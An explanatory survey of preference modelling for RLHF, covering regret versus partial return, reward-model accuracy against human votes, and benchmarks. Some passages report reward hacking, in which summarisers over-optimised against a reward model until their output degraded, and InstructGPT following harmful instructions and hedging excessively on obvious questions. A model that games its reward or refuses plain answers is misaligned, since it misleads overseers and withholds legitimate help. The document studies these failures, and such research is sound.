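P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Regret is the reward that the agent can no longer get because of how it acted. It is zero if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent in a grid world is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of -1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

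| Clip | Partial return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the standard model predicts that raters will split 50–50. The regrets differ by 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet. It also has the higher regret, because the car's prospects have become much worse.

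When chance affects the outcome, a good decision can turn out badly. The general definition of regret therefore compares each move's average result with that of the best available move. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. On average the ticket returns $1, so buying it has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses, and not buying it has a regret of 0. Under partial return, however, a clip of someone buying the winning ticket scores higher than a clip of someone keeping the $2.

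A third preference model uses the change in expected return, R + V(end) − V(start). This equals regret with the sign reversed when outcomes don't involve chance. When they do, good luck raises the score, so the winning ticket comes out far ahead.

### Which model predicts people's choices?

Knox and colleagues tested two models, partial return and regret, on 1,812 comparisons from their delivery game. The raters had learned the game's true reward beforehand. The researchers started with 143 raters and kept 50, removing 58 for poor comprehension and 35 for preferring to hit a sheep. Most clips were three moves long, and the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

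Cross-entropy loss measures how well each model predicted the answers, and lower is better. Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model had 0.57.

These losses mean that partial return typically gave about 54% probability to the answer a person chose, and regret gave about 56%. Neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because raters could answer "same", which gives any model a loss of at least 0.69, and because the researchers had chosen many pairs that were hard to predict.

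A further test gives stronger evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, the change in the van's prospects still affected people's choices, with a correlation of at least 0.3 between the two.

They also fitted a more flexible model, which learned from the data how much weight people give to partial return, the end position and the start position. Relative to a weight of 1 for partial return, the end position had a weight of 0.94 and the start position −0.53. The regret model sets these two weights to 1 and −1, and the partial return model sets both to 0. People therefore gave the end position nearly as much weight as the regret model assumes, but gave the start position only about half as much. The flexible model reached a loss of 0.55, so the regret model is an approximation too.

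Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random. Making an allowance for random answers did not improve any of the three models on these data, perhaps partly because the researchers had already removed the people who made the worst mistakes.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence from four control groups, who received no special guidance on how to choose. Always picking the clip with less regret matched between 56% and 73% of answers, depending on the group. Always picking the clip with the higher partial return matched between 49% and 60%, and did worse in every group. Three groups played the delivery game, and the fourth compared clips from a similar game set in space. The research teams overlap, so this is not an independent check.

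### Agents trained on the human comparisons

Knox and colleagues fitted a reward function to the human comparisons under each model, calculated the best behaviour for that reward function, and scored that behaviour on the game's true reward. On their scale, an agent that moves at random scores 0, the best possible score is 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal.

In this game, both models always produced near-optimal agents with about 180 comparisons or more, although those from the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal agents more often, so a better preference model can reduce the number of comparisons needed.

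The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same true reward. At most training set sizes, the models did about equally well or the regret model did better. The differences were largest with about 90 and 360 comparisons, where the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal performance roughly twice as often as the regret model.

In another test, the software assumed the same preference model that the simulated raters followed. With ten comparisons on each of 100 random maps, the regret model produced near-optimal agents on 66 maps and the partial return model did so on 52. With 3,000 comparisons, the counts rose to 96 and 91. Regret comparisons therefore seem to carry more information than partial return comparisons, even when the software assumes the right model.

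The software did better with regret-based answers when it wrongly assumed partial return than with answers based on partial return when it wrongly assumed regret. Regret may therefore be the riskier assumption if raters depart far from it.

### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

The good results for partial return depend on a type of comparison that the researchers added specifically to help it. Without those comparisons, agents trained under partial return scored −12.7 on the human data, far worse than moving at random. Agents trained under the regret model scored 0.999.

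The cause is the missing zero point described earlier. Suppose every step's reward goes up by c. In a comparison between two clips of n steps, both totals rise by c × n, and the difference stays the same:

(R₁ + cn) − (R₂ + cn) = R₁ − R₂

Partial return therefore predicts the same answers before and after the change, so no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can show which reward is correct. But the full task has no fixed length, because it ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent collects the constant more often on a longer route, so if the constant is large enough, the agent gets more total reward by avoiding the goal.

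Regret does not have this problem. If steps earned reward, moving into the goal would be a mistake, so a rater judging by regret would give different answers.

To fix the problem for partial return, Knox and colleagues included clips that ended before their third move and set the reward after the end to zero. If one clip lasts three moves and the other lasts one, adding a constant c to the reward for each move raises the totals by 3c and c, so the answers now contain information about c. The fix assumes that people attach no value to what happens after the task ends. The researchers are not sure this is true, because a van that finishes early could start another delivery.

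Many experiments avoid the problem by making every attempt the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, so the constant adds the same amount to each attempt's total reward. Results from such tasks do not show whether a learned reward would work in a task that the agent can end or prolong.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to recover what they want to know, which here is a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. Their proof uses the fact that a clip has zero regret only if every move in it is optimal. With every possible comparison, the software can find the clips that no other clip beats, and those clips show the best moves in every position.

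They also prove that partial return can fail even without the constant. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble gains 0.5 on average, so the agent should gamble. If the prize falls to 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average, so the agent should play safe. With either prize, a rater who always chooses the higher partial return ranks a win above playing safe and playing safe above a loss, so the agent cannot learn from the rater's answers whether to gamble.

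Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters make more mistakes when two rewards are closer, so their mistake rate shows how far apart the rewards are. This works only if people's mistakes follow that pattern. A rater who judges by regret can show whether a gamble was worth taking without making any mistakes, because that rater prefers the gamble to playing safe whenever gambling was the right decision, even if the gamble lost.

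### Why the standard model often works anyway

If people judge by regret, we need to explain why so many systems built on partial return succeed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what the standard software learns from regret-based comparisons.

The software fits a score to each move so that the clips people chose tend to have higher totals. If people choose by regret, each move's score is its regret with the sign reversed, which researchers call the optimal advantage. In the grid example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, because the agent incurs a penalty for that step and for another one to undo it.

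These scores differ from the true reward, which subtracts 1 for every step, but they lead to the same best behaviour. They can also be easier to learn from, because the agent finds out at once whether a move was good. In simulated tests, agents needed less practice to learn from these scores than from the true reward.

Small errors in the scores cause the trouble. The best move in each position should score exactly 0. If the software gives several of these moves slightly positive scores, an agent may be able to collect reward forever by walking in a circle. If every circle has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should continue.

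The researchers tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small maps. They compared an agent that treated the scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring move in each position. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total scores along circular paths correctly predicted which agent would do better. Comparisons that include time after the task has ended brought the best moves' scores closer to 0 but did not fully remove the error.

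All the comparisons in this follow-up came from simulated raters that judged by exact regret. It therefore shows how partial return could succeed for the wrong reason, but not that this happened in any particular system. The human data instead fit a mixture in which the start position counts for about half as much as it does in exact regret.

### Changing how people compare

If people do not choose as the software assumes, researchers can change the software or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the latter. All their raters first learned the game's true reward. In each experiment, a control group then compared clips without further guidance.

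In the first experiment, raters saw either each clip's partial return, labelled "score", or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers. This method could not be used in a real project, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the project is meant to learn.

The second experiment trained people to work out one of the two quantities themselves. They saw a worked example, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then compared 50 new pairs without feedback. The question on the screen also changed. People trained on partial return, for instance, had to say which path had the highest "score so far". The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the training and an explicit instruction.

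The third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Another group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should encourage people to judge by partial return. A third group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should encourage them to judge by regret.

The researchers repeated the training experiment with a new game for the final comparisons, and the wording experiment with a game that involved chance. The table shows how often people's answers matched the intended rule. The last column compares the learned rewards with the control group's by how often each led to near-optimal behaviour.

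| Method | Intended rule | People: method, control | Match in control group | Match with method | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 49% | 75% | Better |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | 56% | 76% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 54% | 76% | Worse |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 69% | 75% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60% | 86% | Better |
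| | Regret | 10, 10 | 73% | 73% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 55% | 65% | Better |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | 70% | 69% | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 68% | 69% | Better |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 66% | 61% | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect, and so did training people on partial return. There was less room for improvement with regret, because people in the control groups already tended to judge by it.

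Training on partial return produced worse rewards even though people followed the rule. The pairs came from random moves, and few of them contained a clip that ended early, so the software could not work out the constant. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings improved the learned rewards. Getting people to follow the assumed rule is not enough if the rule leaves out necessary information.

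In the new game, a spaceship had to reach Earth, and the rewards were different. People trained on partial return still used it there, but training people on regret had no measurable effect on their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that working out regret and then learning another game tired people out. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial return group 1.2. The regret group also rated its ability to calculate the quantity it was taught at 4.6, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group.

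The regret group's answers in the new game still led to better learned rewards than the control group's. This is hard to attribute to the training, since the regret group's answers matched the regret rule no more often than the control group's did. The researchers used graphs to judge the learned rewards, without a statistical test, and a difference between two groups of ten people could be chance.

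The small groups also make the effects on people's answers less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, but each person supplied about 50, and one person's answers are likely to resemble each other. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment for failing comprehension checks.

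In the game with chance, entering a tunnel sent the van to a random tunnel exit, so a sensible decision could end badly. The control group's answers matched regret and change in expected return about equally often, so they don't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck makes the two differ. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by change in expected return. It had no significant effect on that measure, but it made the answers significantly easier to predict with the regret model.

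Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express a goal, not the goal itself. However, people trained on partial return did not always think it picked the better clip. Asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. The researchers knew the true reward in this experiment, so they could check that nothing important was lost. In an ordinary project, raters who follow a rule they only partly agree with may leave out the part of their judgement that the designers need.

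### Raters who do not know the best move

To judge regret exactly, a rater must know the best behaviour from every position. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less realistic as raters' expertise falls. They designed the delivery game so that people could easily spot bad moves but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. Regret still predicted people's answers better than partial return did. But finding the best route on a small map is much easier than knowing the best way to control a robot with many joints.

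*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) raises the same objection and suggests a less demanding rule. It assumes that people add the reward within the clip to a rough estimate of how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. Suppose a clumsy robot ends a clip close to its goal. Under the regret model, it gets credit for everything a perfect robot could achieve from there, whereas under the *SP3O* rule it gets credit only for what it is likely to achieve itself.

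Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a related preference model called bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own estimate of future reward to the partial return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* writes it as

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(R₁ + V₁) − (R₂ + V₂)]))

where V₁ and V₂ are the rewards that the rater anticipates after each clip.

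The rater's estimate may be wrong. Suppose a rater wants a van to reach its destination quickly and doesn't know that a bridge is closed, so they prefer a clip in which the van heads for that bridge. Software that assumes the rater knows about the closure will count driving to the bridge as a good move, and may learn a reward for being near bridges. Marklund and Van Roy show that recovering the reward from regret-based choices requires raters to have correct beliefs about the environment, but recovering it from choices based on bootstrapped return does not.

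They also show that software that assumes bootstrapped return still learns a suitable reward even if people choose by partial return. But if people choose by bootstrapped return, software that assumes partial return or regret can learn a reward that leads to the wrong behaviour. Bootstrapped return is therefore the safer assumption in theory.

The human data do not show which of these models is best. Knox and colleagues also tested a similar model that adds the partial return to the best possible future reward and ignores the start position. The regret model produced good agents at least as often as this alternative at every size of training set. But the flexible model's weight for the start position was −0.53, about halfway between the alternative's 0 and the regret model's −1. People in that study had also learned the game before comparing clips, so their beliefs about it were unusually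 accurate.

### From grid worlds to robots and text

The evidence that people judge by regret comes from small grid worlds, mostly with three-move clips. The reward in these worlds depended on six known features, such as sheep and coins, so the software had to learn only six numbers. The regret and partial return models may differ less on longer clips. In Knox and colleagues' tests with error-free simulated raters, partial return did about as well as regret when clips lasted 20 moves.

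Regret is also harder to compute. Each time the software adjusts its estimate of the reward, the best possible behaviour changes, and so does the regret of every clip. To keep this manageable, Knox and colleagues prepared 70 behaviours in advance and used the best of them to approximate the best possible behaviour. It is unclear how to choose such a set for a complex robot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that starts from the regret model but trains the agent's behaviour directly, so it never needs to calculate regret.

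For language models, the distinction between regret and partial return largely disappears when raters compare single answers. Both answers start from the same prompt, so V(start) is the same for both and cancels out. If the task ends with the answer, V(end) is zero. The comparison then depends only on the difference between the answers' own rewards, as it does under partial return. Knox and colleagues point out in their follow-up that the usual training procedure would stay the same under the regret model, but the learned number would have a different meaning.

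Whether the score measures reward or regret matters in a conversation, where an answer affects what the user asks next. Developers usually train a model to maximize the score of each reply separately, ignoring the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards are meant to be added up over a task. If raters judge by regret, the score already reflects the later conversation, and choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct.

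The difference would matter in practice if developers started adding up scores over whole conversations. A rater might prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because the question should lead to a better answer later. If the software treats that preference as a reward for the question itself, the model could learn to keep asking questions.

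## Do reward models for text agree with people on real prompts?

Text has no benchmark score that people trust to grade a finished model, as robots and Atari games do. The closest thing for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that ROUGE scores matched a human rater's preference between two summaries about 57% of the time when both came from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. When both came from a model trained on human comparisons, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

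Researchers therefore test reward models against new human judgments. Some collect new comparisons and count how often the reward model picks the same answer as the rater. Others train a language model with the reward model and ask people whether the language model's answers have improved. The second test costs far more, and a reward model that does well on the first may not do well on the second.

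### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a model to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. They defined a good summary by their own judgement of how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who cannot read the original. They could therefore judge the same pairs of summaries as the raters and measure how well the raters followed the intended objective.

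In an earlier project, raters liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters paid training, detailed instructions and regular feedback, and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post. On a subset of comparisons, raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time. Two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 percentage points), so the raters matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched one another.

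The team fitted reward models to about 65,000 comparisons and used them to train summarisers. About 70% of the time, people preferred the larger summariser's summaries to those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Its summaries were longer, and adjusting for length lowered the figure to about 65%.

The table shows how often the larger reward model and a rater picked the same summary, and how often two raters did.

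| Source of the summaries | Reward model and rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that imitates human summaries | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Larger model that imitates human summaries | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Larger model after training on the reward model | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| Model that summarises news articles | 66.5% | 66.9% |

In every row, the reward model did about as well as a second rater, even on news, although it had learned only from Reddit posts. It did worse in the third row, on text it had shaped, but raters also agreed less about those pairs. Two summaries from a well-trained model are often close in quality and hard to rank.

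In another test, raters made small edits to improve existing summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias against shorter summaries is systematic, so more comparisons of the same kind would not average it out.

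The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time, presumably because many other Reddit posts end with a request for advice. The larger model scored the unaltered summary higher 74.5% of the time.

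### Training too hard on the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could trust the reward model once a summariser was training to please it. They trained several summarisers to maximise

r(x, y) − β log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, p is the probability that the summariser in training writes that summary, and p₀ is the probability that the starting model writes it. The second term is the same kind of penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its starting point. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the summariser can move further from the starting model to get a higher score from the reward model.

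Raters compared each summariser's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more, but the raters eventually liked them less.

The average of the logarithm in the formula measures how far a summariser has moved from its starting point, and is zero if nothing has changed. Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a summariser at a distance of 250. They describe these summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, although the summaries still conveyed the gist of the post. The two summarisers behind the main results were at distances of 14 and 18.

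The experiment used an earlier, smaller reward model, so quality might peak at a different point with the final one. In a similar test, the researchers generated N summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they scored summaries with ROUGE than when they used any of the reward models.

Held-out comparisons can miss this problem because, as noted earlier, training produces answers unlike the ones they contain.

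### Customers' prompts and unfamiliar raters

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever tasks OpenAI's customers submitted. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try models, and used at most 200 from any one customer. They split the data by customer, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

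The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had not been trained on almost as well as those of raters they had. But all the raters had passed the same screening test, which assessed, among other things, how well they agreed with the researchers and how they handled sensitive prompts.

The separate group of raters who gave similar verdicts on the finished system had not taken the screening test, so that result did not depend on it, but they were hired through the same companies. The raters who supplied the training data were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the experiment shows little about how people with different backgrounds would have judged.

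Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when making comparisons for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from a standard that differed from the intended objective. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons could not reveal the difference, because those comparisons also followed the training instructions.

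The trained system still became more truthful in some respects. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure. The researchers suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what a model knows. If so, the reward model learned the raters' preference correctly but also applied it to questions with obvious answers.

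### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In each OpenAI study, researchers built one system and showed that people liked it. Neither study could show whether a reward model that agrees more with people also trains a better system. Testing that requires comparing several reward models while keeping the rest of the training process the same. Frick and colleagues ran that experiment in 2024 to build a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

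They used Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. From its records they took 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 leading models. They measured how often each reward model picked the winner, leaving out ties. They also made a second test from 2,555 questions whose answers a program can check. Then they tested which of these measurements predicted success in training:

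1. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from the voting site and 1,000 from two academic benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each.
2. Nine popular reward models each scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer with the highest score became the "chosen" answer, and another, picked at random from the ranking, became the "rejected" one.
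3. The researchers trained nine copies of the Llama model, one on each reward model's choices. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.
4. For six days in September 2024, visitors to the site compared answers from the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. Each pairing received about 190 votes.

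The nine copies differed only in the reward model used to choose their training data, so any difference in votes beyond chance came from the reward model. In the table, rank correlation measures how closely the reward model's ranking of the 20 leading models matched the voters' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the voters' score for the copy trained with that reward model, on a scale like that of chess ratings.

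| Reward model | Picks the voter's choice | Rank correlation | Score of trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
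| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| *Starting model, no further training* | | | 1178 |

The best copy scored 38 points above the starting model, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies did clearly better than the starting model, and the other five scored close enough to it that the difference could be chance.

Accuracy on individual pairs was the best predictor of these scores, while rank correlation had almost no predictive value. For example, Skywork Gemma ranked the 20 leading models almost exactly as voters did, yet it picked the voter's choice less often than any of the others, and the copy trained with it did no better than the starting model. Mistakes on single pairs can cancel out over thousands of votes on whole models, but they do not cancel out in the same way during training, because the language model learns from each chosen answer. In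 *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online account of the project, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to select a reward model for training and rank correlation to select one for ranking models.

A reward model's score in its weakest category, such as coding, mathematics or following instructions, also predicted the votes slightly better than its average score did. The correlation with accuracy reached 0.80 when the researchers focused on low category scores. They suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

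Each of these correlations is based on nine data points. For the benchmark's headline figure of 0.77, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measure and category, and the best of so many will look better than it is. The ranking of the measures is therefore much less certain than the basic result that some popular reward models improved the language model and others did not.

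The same caution applies to Frick and colleagues' finding that higher scores on RewardBench, an earlier and widely used test of reward models, went with fewer votes. They picked their nine reward models partly because the models did well on RewardBench, and a test can predict little about the differences among models that all score highly on it.

Length was a problem here too. A rule that always picks the longer answer would have matched voters 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models did. One of those three was OffsetBias, whose developers designed its training data to reduce bias. OffsetBias still produced the fourth-best copy, so accuracy may overstate the value of agreeing with voters for the wrong reason. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, the nine reward models were right between 46% and 63% of the time. Some drop on these pairs is expected,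 because voters usually prefer longer answers.

The training method, DPO, also limits what the votes can show. Each reward model scored one fixed set of answers written by the starting model. Training therefore could not find and reinforce new answers with mistakenly high scores, which is how Stiennon and colleagues' summarisers went wrong. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that methods with a greater risk of over-optimisation may need different measures.

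### Agreement with voters in 2026

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, tested two reward models on prompts that had human votes from the same website, now called Arena. They mainly wanted to rank 18 recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by combining benchmark results with reward-model scores that stand in for voters. This method needs reward models that agree with voters.

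One was the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The other was Arena's unreleased model, which is about four times as large and learned from more than five million human comparisons.

| Prompts | Pairs | Public reward model | Arena's reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

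Because the samples are small, the public model's result on coding has a margin of error of about seven points. The model may be barely better than guessing on those prompts. Its six-point deficit on specialist knowledge could be due to chance, but the gaps on coding, mathematics and everyday requests are too large to be explained that way.

Arena's model may lead because of its size, the amount of training data or the source of that data. Arena runs the voting site, so the model probably learned from the same kind of voter who judged the test pairs. That would help it on this test, but might help less in predicting other people's judgments.

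The difference had a large effect on the rankings. On everyday requests, the two reward models' rankings of the 18 language models correlated at only 0.25. In the three specialist areas, rankings from Arena's model had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the site's public leaderboards, compared with 0.25 to 0.54 for those from the public model. The 2026 result shows that a reward model with low accuracy on pairs doesn't always rank language models well, though Frick and colleagues had found that it could. If a reward model consistently favours one developer's style, adding more prompts will not remove the error.

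It is hard to tell from these numbers whether reward models have improved since 2022. The public model's range of 57% to 71% is no better than the 69.6% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for unfamiliar raters, but its task may be harder. Recent language models rarely make the obvious mistakes that once made comparisons easy, and a single visitor's vote may be less reliable than a trained contractor's choice.

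Models trained on older human data also predict people's choices imperfectly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* trained ten language models to predict human choices in a public dataset from Anthropic. None reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of preferred from rejected answers. The best score rose to 0.84 when the models were also given four properties of each answer: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the prompt in meaning. Simple properties like these evidently help predict what people choose, but a reward model that relies on them may also teach a language model to produce them without making its answers better.

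### Tests with a correct answer

Many recent tests of reward models use answers known to be right or wrong instead of human votes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares nine text-based tests, including itself. Two grade reward models by agreement with a human or language model judge, and the other seven by correctness.

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* come from people who agreed to share their conversations with chatbots, and the researchers had not released these prompts before. For most prompts in the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The method for deciding which answer is good depends on the subject. Programs check whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". For factual questions, two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate. The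 researchers checked every mathematics example by hand.

Malik and colleagues chose this approach because human preferences are subjective, and they did not want to treat one group's taste as the target. A high score therefore means that a reward model can recognise an answer to a real request that is accurate or follows instructions, but it does not show whether the person who made the request would have liked that answer best.

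The public reward model in *DualEval* scored 78.4% on *RewardBench 2*, among the best of more than 100 reward models, but matched Arena's voters on only 57% to 71% of pairs. The figures are not directly comparable, because *RewardBench 2* offers four answers and Arena offers two. But picking one answer out of four is harder, so the format is unlikely to explain the lower agreement with voters.

One part of the test covers questions with several correct answers, which the voting-site figures leave out by excluding ties. For example, a chatbot asked to name a colour of the rainbow can correctly answer "red" or "green". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than any gap among the correct answers. Otherwise, training may teach the chatbot to always say "red". The leading models scored between 67% and 91%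 on this part.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in practice. Scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-N, in which the reward model picks from a set of finished answers. They were a helpful but less reliable guide to results from reinforcement learning. A reward model is usually built from an existing language model, and the results could be much worse if that model came from a different family than the one being trained. The reward model with the highest score may therefore be a poor choice for a particular project. These tests measured performance on standard benchmarks, so unlike Frick and colleagues' votes, they do not show whether people would prefer the resulting systems.

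### Whose prompts and whose judgement

The five main studies in this section drew on different people, both to write the prompts and to decide which answers were better.

| Study | Who wrote the prompts | Who decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users | Trained contractors |
| Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI customers and some contractors | Trained contractors |
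| Frick and colleagues | Visitors to a voting site | The same visitors |
| Li and colleagues | Visitors to the same site, after filtering by a language model | The same visitors |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly chatbot users | Programs, language models and the researchers |

To measure how much the choice of prompts can matter, Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large public collections of language tasks drawn mostly from existing academic datasets. They then compared each copy with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

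The academic collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as sorting texts into categories or answering factual questions. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while around 57% asked for open-ended writing or ideas. The difference in prompts doesn't explain the whole gap, because InstructGPT had also learned from human comparisons and the other two had not. But the FLAN and T0 versions also did slightly worse than a version of GPT-3 trained only on example answers to prompts like the customers'.

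Smaller changes in the source of the prompts made less difference. Customers had written the test prompts to use with InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

Prompts from real users still represent only some users. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The researchers used only prompts from the Playground, not from customers' finished products, and over 96% of the data was in English. On the voting site, 55% of the test prompts were in English and the rest were in more than 120 other languages. But its visitors chose to use a site for comparing chatbots, and some may have been testing the models instead of asking for something they needed.

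The voting site has a clear advantage because its voters wrote the prompts themselves, while Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had to guess what a stranger wanted.

Frick and colleagues' main result depends on this match between prompts and judges. The accuracy test used votes from the site, prompts from the site made up most of the training data, and visitors to the site judged the trained copies. Accuracy on one group's comparisons predicted what the same kind of people would like on the same kind of prompt. A hospital or school that chose a reward model by its accuracy on voting-site data would be assuming that its own users ask for similar things and judge the answers similarly.

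The person who writes a prompt may not be the person who reads the answer, because many of OpenAI's customers were building products for others. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

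## Can a language model's judgements stand in for human comparisons?

Language models labelled much of the public data for training reward models. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that one experiment cost $3,150 and took days with human raters, but cost $70 and took hours with language models as the raters.

Some researchers want to use a language model's labels to find out which training method works best before they pay people for comparisons. Others want to train the finished system on the model's labels. Labels that work well for either purpose can work poorly for the other.

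### How a language model becomes a rater

A language model acting as a rater receives a written request, typically containing guidelines, a few worked examples, the user's prompt and two answers, and replies with its choice. Simulated raters in robotics choose by adding up a known score, but a language model's choice depends on what it learned in training, so researchers have to measure how often people agree with it.

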